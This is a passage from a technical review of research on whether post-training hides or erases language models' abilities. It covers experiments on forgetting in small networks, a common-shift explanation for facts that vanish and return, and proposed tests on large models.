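As the researchers calculated these ratios, 0.16 means the trained writers chose the model's passage about 29% of the time, and 8.16 means they chose it about 74% of the time, so their preference reversed. General readers already thought the prompted models wrote better than the human writers, and fine-tuning strengthened that preference. Fine-tuning also removed many signs of machine writing. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

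Fine-tuning can therefore make an assistant very good at imitating an author for a few hundred words. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning restored an ability lost in post-training, because every model in it was already an assistant and GPT-4o's base model wasn't tested. The prompted passages also came from three models and covered more authors, so comparing the two columns doesn't fully isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

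Some of the evidence suggests that training restored an ability the model already had. A model's success had almost no relation to how much of an author's work it had trained on, whereas learning a style from scratch should become easier with more examples. This is only a hint, because even the smallest collection may have been large enough to teach the style. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning hid most of a large Llama model's memory of books, and that fine-tuning on one novelist brought back much of its memory of other authors' books too.

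Remembering a book is different from writing a new passage in its style. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works probably restores some of the model's lost ability to write in that author's style and also teaches it new things about the style. A better test would fine-tune a base model and its assistant version on the same author and have readers compare their writing at several points during training. It should also include an author whose books neither model saw in pretraining, because any success with that author would have to come from new learning or general writing skill.

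### Why text prediction can stay worse

These recoveries can be compatible with the retraining test by Li and colleagues, even though RLHF models in that test still predicted human text less well than base models after both had trained on it. One reason is that predicting text requires recovering much more. Sheikh's model needed to resume its reasoning, and Dierking and colleagues' models had to choose between two answers, so in each case one consistent change in behavior could correct many answers.

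Perplexity also depends on how well a model predicts unusual words. A model could regain its old knowledge and habits within a few updates and look fully restored on tests while its perplexity stayed higher.

The studies also used different standards for recovery. Dierking and colleagues and Tang and colleagues compared their repaired models with the original model, while Li and colleagues compared theirs with a base model that had received the same extra training. Suppose a base model has a perplexity of 10 on some documents and its RLHF version has 14, and that training both on similar documents lowers these figures to 8 and 9. The RLHF model's 9 is better than the base model's original 10 but worse than its new 8, so the RLHF model has recovered by the first standard but not by Li and colleagues'. Centaur likewise predicted human choices better after its training, but this doesn't show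 that it recovered a lost ability.

Li and colleagues tested finished chat models that had gone through extensive post-training, while most of the recovery experiments tried to reverse much shorter and narrower training. They also reported the gap after retraining but not how it changed during retraining, so it may have been closing slowly.

A longer version of their experiment could help settle the question. Researchers could take an early copy of the base model, saved during pretraining, that predicts text about as badly as the RLHF model, then train it and the RLHF model on the same broad collection of documents. If the RLHF model caught up with the base model much sooner than the early copy did, most of its lost ability was probably hidden. If the two improved at the same rate, erasure would be more likely, because the RLHF model would have no visible advantage from having once predicted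 text well.

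## Experiments on forgetting in small networks trained on artificial data

Nobody can list everything a large language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell what it still stores after post-training. Researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on artificial data. They write the rules or facts themselves, check that the network has learned them, and then track its outputs separately from what its internal activity still encodes. Two studies from late 2026 that took this approach both found a fast kind of forgetting that leaves most of the stored knowledge intact and a slow kind that damages it.

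### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, invented a grammar with 24 symbols. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. In each round, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, so after four rounds the sequence has 16. The network receives only these 16. In every round, each symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair stands for two different symbols, so the rules make it possible to work back from a sequence to the symbols that produced it. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences, far too many to memorize.

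The researchers trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar. They then deleted half of the rules for every symbol and continued ordinary next-token training on sequences using only the remaining rules. The new data introduced no new rules, and the training did not explicitly penalize using the deleted ones, so this is a simple case of SFT on a narrower range of text.

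They measured three things during this second phase:

- **Production:** how often the network used deleted rules in sequences it generated.
- **Encoding:** how similar the network's internal activity was when they swapped a pair for a deleted synonym. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats the two pairs as the same symbol.
- **Use in context:** how well the network predicted the last token when earlier parts of the sequence used deleted rules.

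Deleted rules made up half of the network's output at first but soon almost disappeared. The encoding hardly changed during this time, and the network could still use deleted rules in the context to make good predictions. The encoding decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps, and predictions from contexts with deleted rules got worse at about the same time.

The network's loss on sequences made entirely with deleted rules rose early and kept rising, even while the encoding was intact. Higher perplexity on text outside the fine-tuning data is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost the underlying information.

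Even when prompted with the first half of a sequence containing many deleted rules, the network completed it almost entirely with the remaining ones. An ability can therefore survive even if a prompt full of relevant examples doesn't bring it out.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the network on the full grammar from different points in the second phase and compared it with a new network learning the grammar from scratch, a control that most recovery experiments on real models lack. When retraining began before the encoding decayed, the network relearned the rules of the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them. When retraining began after the decay, only the top level kept this advantage, and the other three levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

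Relearning began to slow before the encoding decayed, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable. This supports the earlier warning that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that information is gone. The comparison used only one trained network, so the exact times are uncertain.

### A steady push and accumulated noise

The network forgets quickly because the training signal is strong and consistent. Suppose it gives six continuations a probability of 1/6 each, and the new data contain only three of them, each a third of the time. In a simplified version of the network, the first training step pushes each prediction in proportion to the difference between its new and old probabilities. That difference is +1/6 for the continuations that remain and −1/6 for those that were deleted. Each batch pushes the predictions in roughly the same direction.

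The signal is weaker for rules higher in the grammar, because they have less influence on any single token. If m is the number of rules kept for each symbol, the time needed to suppress a rule at level ℓ grows roughly as m^(ℓ/2). With m = 3, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. The measured times fit this formula, but the derivation fully accounts only for the lowest level.

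The slow loss comes from noise. Once the network's output has adapted, the average push on its encoding of deleted rules is close to zero. Each batch is still a random sample, so the weights keep moving slightly. The researchers used Adam, a common training algorithm that makes each update about as large as the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. After t steps, a weight has therefore moved by about:

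- ηt if the updates all push in the same direction
- η√t if their directions are random, because many of them cancel out

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the output change three times sooner and the encoding decay nine times sooner. Training at three learning rates confirmed this. Another test changed the loss to ignore tokens to which the network already assigned very low probability. This removed the remaining pressure against the deleted rules, but the encoding decayed on the same schedule, so an ability can decay even when nothing in the training works against it.

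This scaling may help explain why Joshi and colleagues found that gentler SFT causes less forgetting. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the steps needed to learn a new task, but it quadruples the steps before noise causes the same amount of drift. In the grammar experiment, pulling the weights towards their pretrained values left the fast loss unchanged and, when the pull was strong enough, preserved the encoding throughout the run. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, made the encoding decay sooner when the pull was strong enough.

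### The same test in English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then continued training on English alone. The network almost stopped writing French well before step 100. Its internal activity still differed between coherent and shuffled French sentences until then, and the difference began to fade after about step 100.

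When the researchers resumed training on both languages from step 100, the network recovered its French almost immediately. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training as a network that had never learned French. They found the same general pattern with English and Turkish.

The "slow" loss happened quite quickly here. One hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pretraining text, and 1,000 steps covered 1%. The small network may have had little spare capacity to retain a language it was no longer being trained on. The researchers also didn't repeat the learning-rate test on natural language, so English may have displaced French directly, rather than noise gradually degrading it.

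The evidence from larger models is weaker. When coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained to use a single style of indentation or text formatting, they showed a similar separation between the two kinds of loss only in "limited cases".

### Facts that disappear and come back

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied facts instead of grammar. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used biographies of imaginary people, but in their experiment many facts returned without retraining on old examples.

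The researchers trained a transformer on two groups of 2,000 people until it recalled every fact about them. Each group had its own set of possible answers, such as hometowns and employers. The researchers then trained the same transformer on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's set.

In a network with standard transformer layers, recall of the first group fell from 100% to 53% after 30 steps, rose to 93%, and then slowly declined to about 75%. Recall of the second group barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly but did not collapse.

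The network retained the first group's facts through the collapse. Even at the collapse's lowest point, it ranked the correct answer first among the first group's possible answers for 97% of the facts. It answered wrongly because it now ranked an answer from the other set even higher.

### How a common shift hides a fact

To explain this pattern, Palit and colleagues built a minimal memory with two layers. It looks up each fact with a key that combines a part common to all facts with a part unique to that fact:

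key = √α × common part + √(1 − α) × unique part

A larger α means the facts have more in common. For example, questions about two people's hometowns differ only in the names. The first layer turns the key into an internal state. A normalization step then rescales that state to a fixed length, as normalization layers in transformers do, and the second layer uses it to score every possible answer.

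For example, suppose Ann is one of the old people and comes from Boston, while all the new people come from Oslo or Lima. The common part of her state raises the scores of Oslo and Lima equally. Her individual part gives Boston the highest score and Denver half as much. Dividing both parts by the length of the whole state and multiplying by 10 gives these scores:

| Stage | Common part | Individual part | Boston | Denver | Oslo and Lima |
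|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 0 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Collapse | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Recovery | 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

Every new person comes from Oslo or Lima, so the first updates all push the common part in the same direction. This changes Ann's state too, although she isn't in the new data. Her individual part is unchanged, and Boston still ranks above Denver, but Oslo and Lima now rank above both.

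Normalization later reverses this shift. Suppose Karim is a new person from Lima. At first his individual part favors a wrong answer. A larger common part helps because it favors the new cities and makes the misleading individual part relatively smaller. Once the network has learned to associate Karim with Lima, the common part interferes with the correct answer because it favors Oslo just as much as Lima and weakens the part that distinguishes them. Training therefore shrinks the common part, which makes Boston the top answer for Ann again.

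If s is the size of the common shift and σ the size of the individual part, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ × shared margin − s × individual margin

Each margin measures how much that part favors the correct answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. The shared margin falls to about zero once the network predicts only the new cities. The individual margin is negative while the new facts' individual parts are wrong and positive once they are right, and this change of sign makes the shift shrink. When the researchers removed normalization from the minimal memory, the old facts never recovered.

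Each new fact also changes Ann's individual part slightly, especially if the new fact's key resembles hers. These changes differ from one old fact to the next, so reversing the common shift doesn't undo them, and they slowly reduce recall. When the minimal memory got an old fact wrong, its answer matched the most similar new fact twice as often as it matched a random new fact.

The researchers tested this explanation on the transformer by subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores. This raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 53% to 99%, leaving only the slow erosion.

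### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then trained OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. Before this training, the model recalled 87% of 422 old test facts.

The change to a weight matrix is a sum of simpler changes, each of which responds to one pattern of input and produces one pattern of output. The researchers removed the largest of these from each of 112 matrices, about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. They did this on copies of the model, so the training itself continued unchanged. The table shows recall as a percentage:

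| New facts | Training step | Old facts, trained | Old facts, after removal | New facts, trained | New facts, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random change of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. The edit also brought the model's loss on ordinary text close to its original level, which suggests that part of its lost ability to predict text was hidden too.

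The edit improved recall of old facts but considerably reduced recall of new ones. To check whether it merely undid some of the training, the researchers compared the edited model with an earlier version that recalled as many new facts. For real products, when both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the earlier version 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, the edited model's advantage was smaller, at 79% against 72%.

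Without the edit, old facts partly returned when the model learned about invented people, but not when it learned about real products. The researchers attribute this difference to the product data, where the type of product gives a clue about who made it. The common shift therefore keeps helping the model choose the right manufacturer, so training does not reverse it. This explanation needs more tests because the two datasets also differ in other ways. Assistant responses also share many features, including tone and layout, so abilities that post-training hides may usually stay hidden unless someone tries to restore them.

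### Where the two accounts differ

The old facts in the biography experiment could return because they didn't conflict with the new data. The network could recall both Ann's hometown and Karim's. In the grammar experiment, using a deleted rule was an error under the new data, so training did not encourage the network to use it again.

The slow loss in the grammar experiment came from random updates, which continued for as long as training did, whereas in the minimal memory it came from errors on the new facts and slowed as those errors shrank. Training on a constant supply of fresh examples may therefore do more lasting damage than learning a small fixed set of facts.

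Changing the learning rate could show which explanation fits a particular case. If halving it doubles the time before old facts erode, a steady push is probably responsible, whereas quadrupling the time would suggest noise. Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate, but they reported how deep the collapse was and when it ended, not how fast the later erosion was.

### Spare capacity

Small networks may exaggerate forgetting because they have less room for new information. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) pretrained networks with 6 million parameters, then trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A network pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not.

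This result suggests that Majumdar's assumption that a network's capacity is already full fits some models much better than others. Developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so those may be close to their limit. At the same pretraining loss, larger networks forgot less, presumably because they had more spare capacity. However, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites an earlier study in which forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

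Marek and colleagues also found that a post-trained model can still produce text like that used in pretraining. Given only the token that marks the start of a document, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct began a medical trial report, an article on Cinderella and a Python program. When they taught the model a hardware language, penalizing changes to its predictions on such text prevented almost all forgetting on three knowledge and reasoning tests. The model had therefore kept a useful sample of its pretraining knowledge, although this doesn't show that it still predicts web pages as well as its base model.

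### Long reinforcement learning on large models

Neither of the two main studies tested reinforcement learning, which differs from SFT in ways that could make forgetting faster or slower. In Lai and colleagues' comparison, the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO. If noise were the only cause of decay and everything else were equal, GRPO would need 100 times as many steps to cause the same amount of decay. But reward signals are often noisy, and Adam's updates stay about the same size however noisy the signal is, so a larger share of each RL update might be random.

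Changes in the weights suggest that reinforcement learning disrupts a model less than SFT does. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that released models trained with RLVR kept 36% to 92% of their stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. The two versions of ProRL kept 38% and 36% despite their long training. Rounding explains part of this stability, because these models store weights at a precision too low to record very small changes. *ISO* (2026) compared two models trained from the same 14-billion-parameter base and found that a measure of overall weight structure changed far less with RLVR than with SFT.

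A model can lose abilities even when its weights change little. ProRL still lost more solvable questions than it gained. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* also found severe forgetting when models that process images learned a series of varied reasoning tasks through reinforcement learning.

Removing the largest direction from each update would probably not work as a repair after RLVR, because it could erase most of what RLVR had taught the model. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) added only that direction to the starting model, scaled up to the size of the full update, and recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

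Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that keeping only the largest direction usually lowered scores on other abilities. For one 32-billion-parameter model, instruction following fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and MMLU from 86.5% to 83.4%. They conclude that the smaller directions help protect general abilities. But the scaling itself may have lowered the scores, because it made the largest direction much stronger than it was in the trained model.

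Narrow SFT does produce a common shift in larger models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters finetuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. Even on unrelated web text, the models' activations had shifted in a consistent direction that revealed the training topic. Removing the shift improved predictions on pretraining text in two of three models tested. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so a single common shift may not explain much of what a general assistant loses.

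### A test on a large model

Part of the method for testing these ideas on a large model already exists. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked features inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 13 points during GRPO. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all versions of the model, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. The model was trained briefly on mathematics, so the analysis could have missed changes in how it represents other material, such as French fiction.

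A fuller test would save versions of a large model throughout a long reinforcement-learning run, then repeat the run at half the learning rate. Researchers would measure each version's loss and internal features on several kinds of text absent from the training. They could then subtract the average change in the model's token scores for each kind of text. If this restored most of the lost accuracy, a common shift would be the likely cause. If the features took four times as long to decay at the lower learning rate, noise would be the better explanation.

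A change in internal features could mean only that the model now stores the same information in another form, so researchers would also need to run the relearning test from the previous section on each saved version, with an early copy of the base model for comparison.
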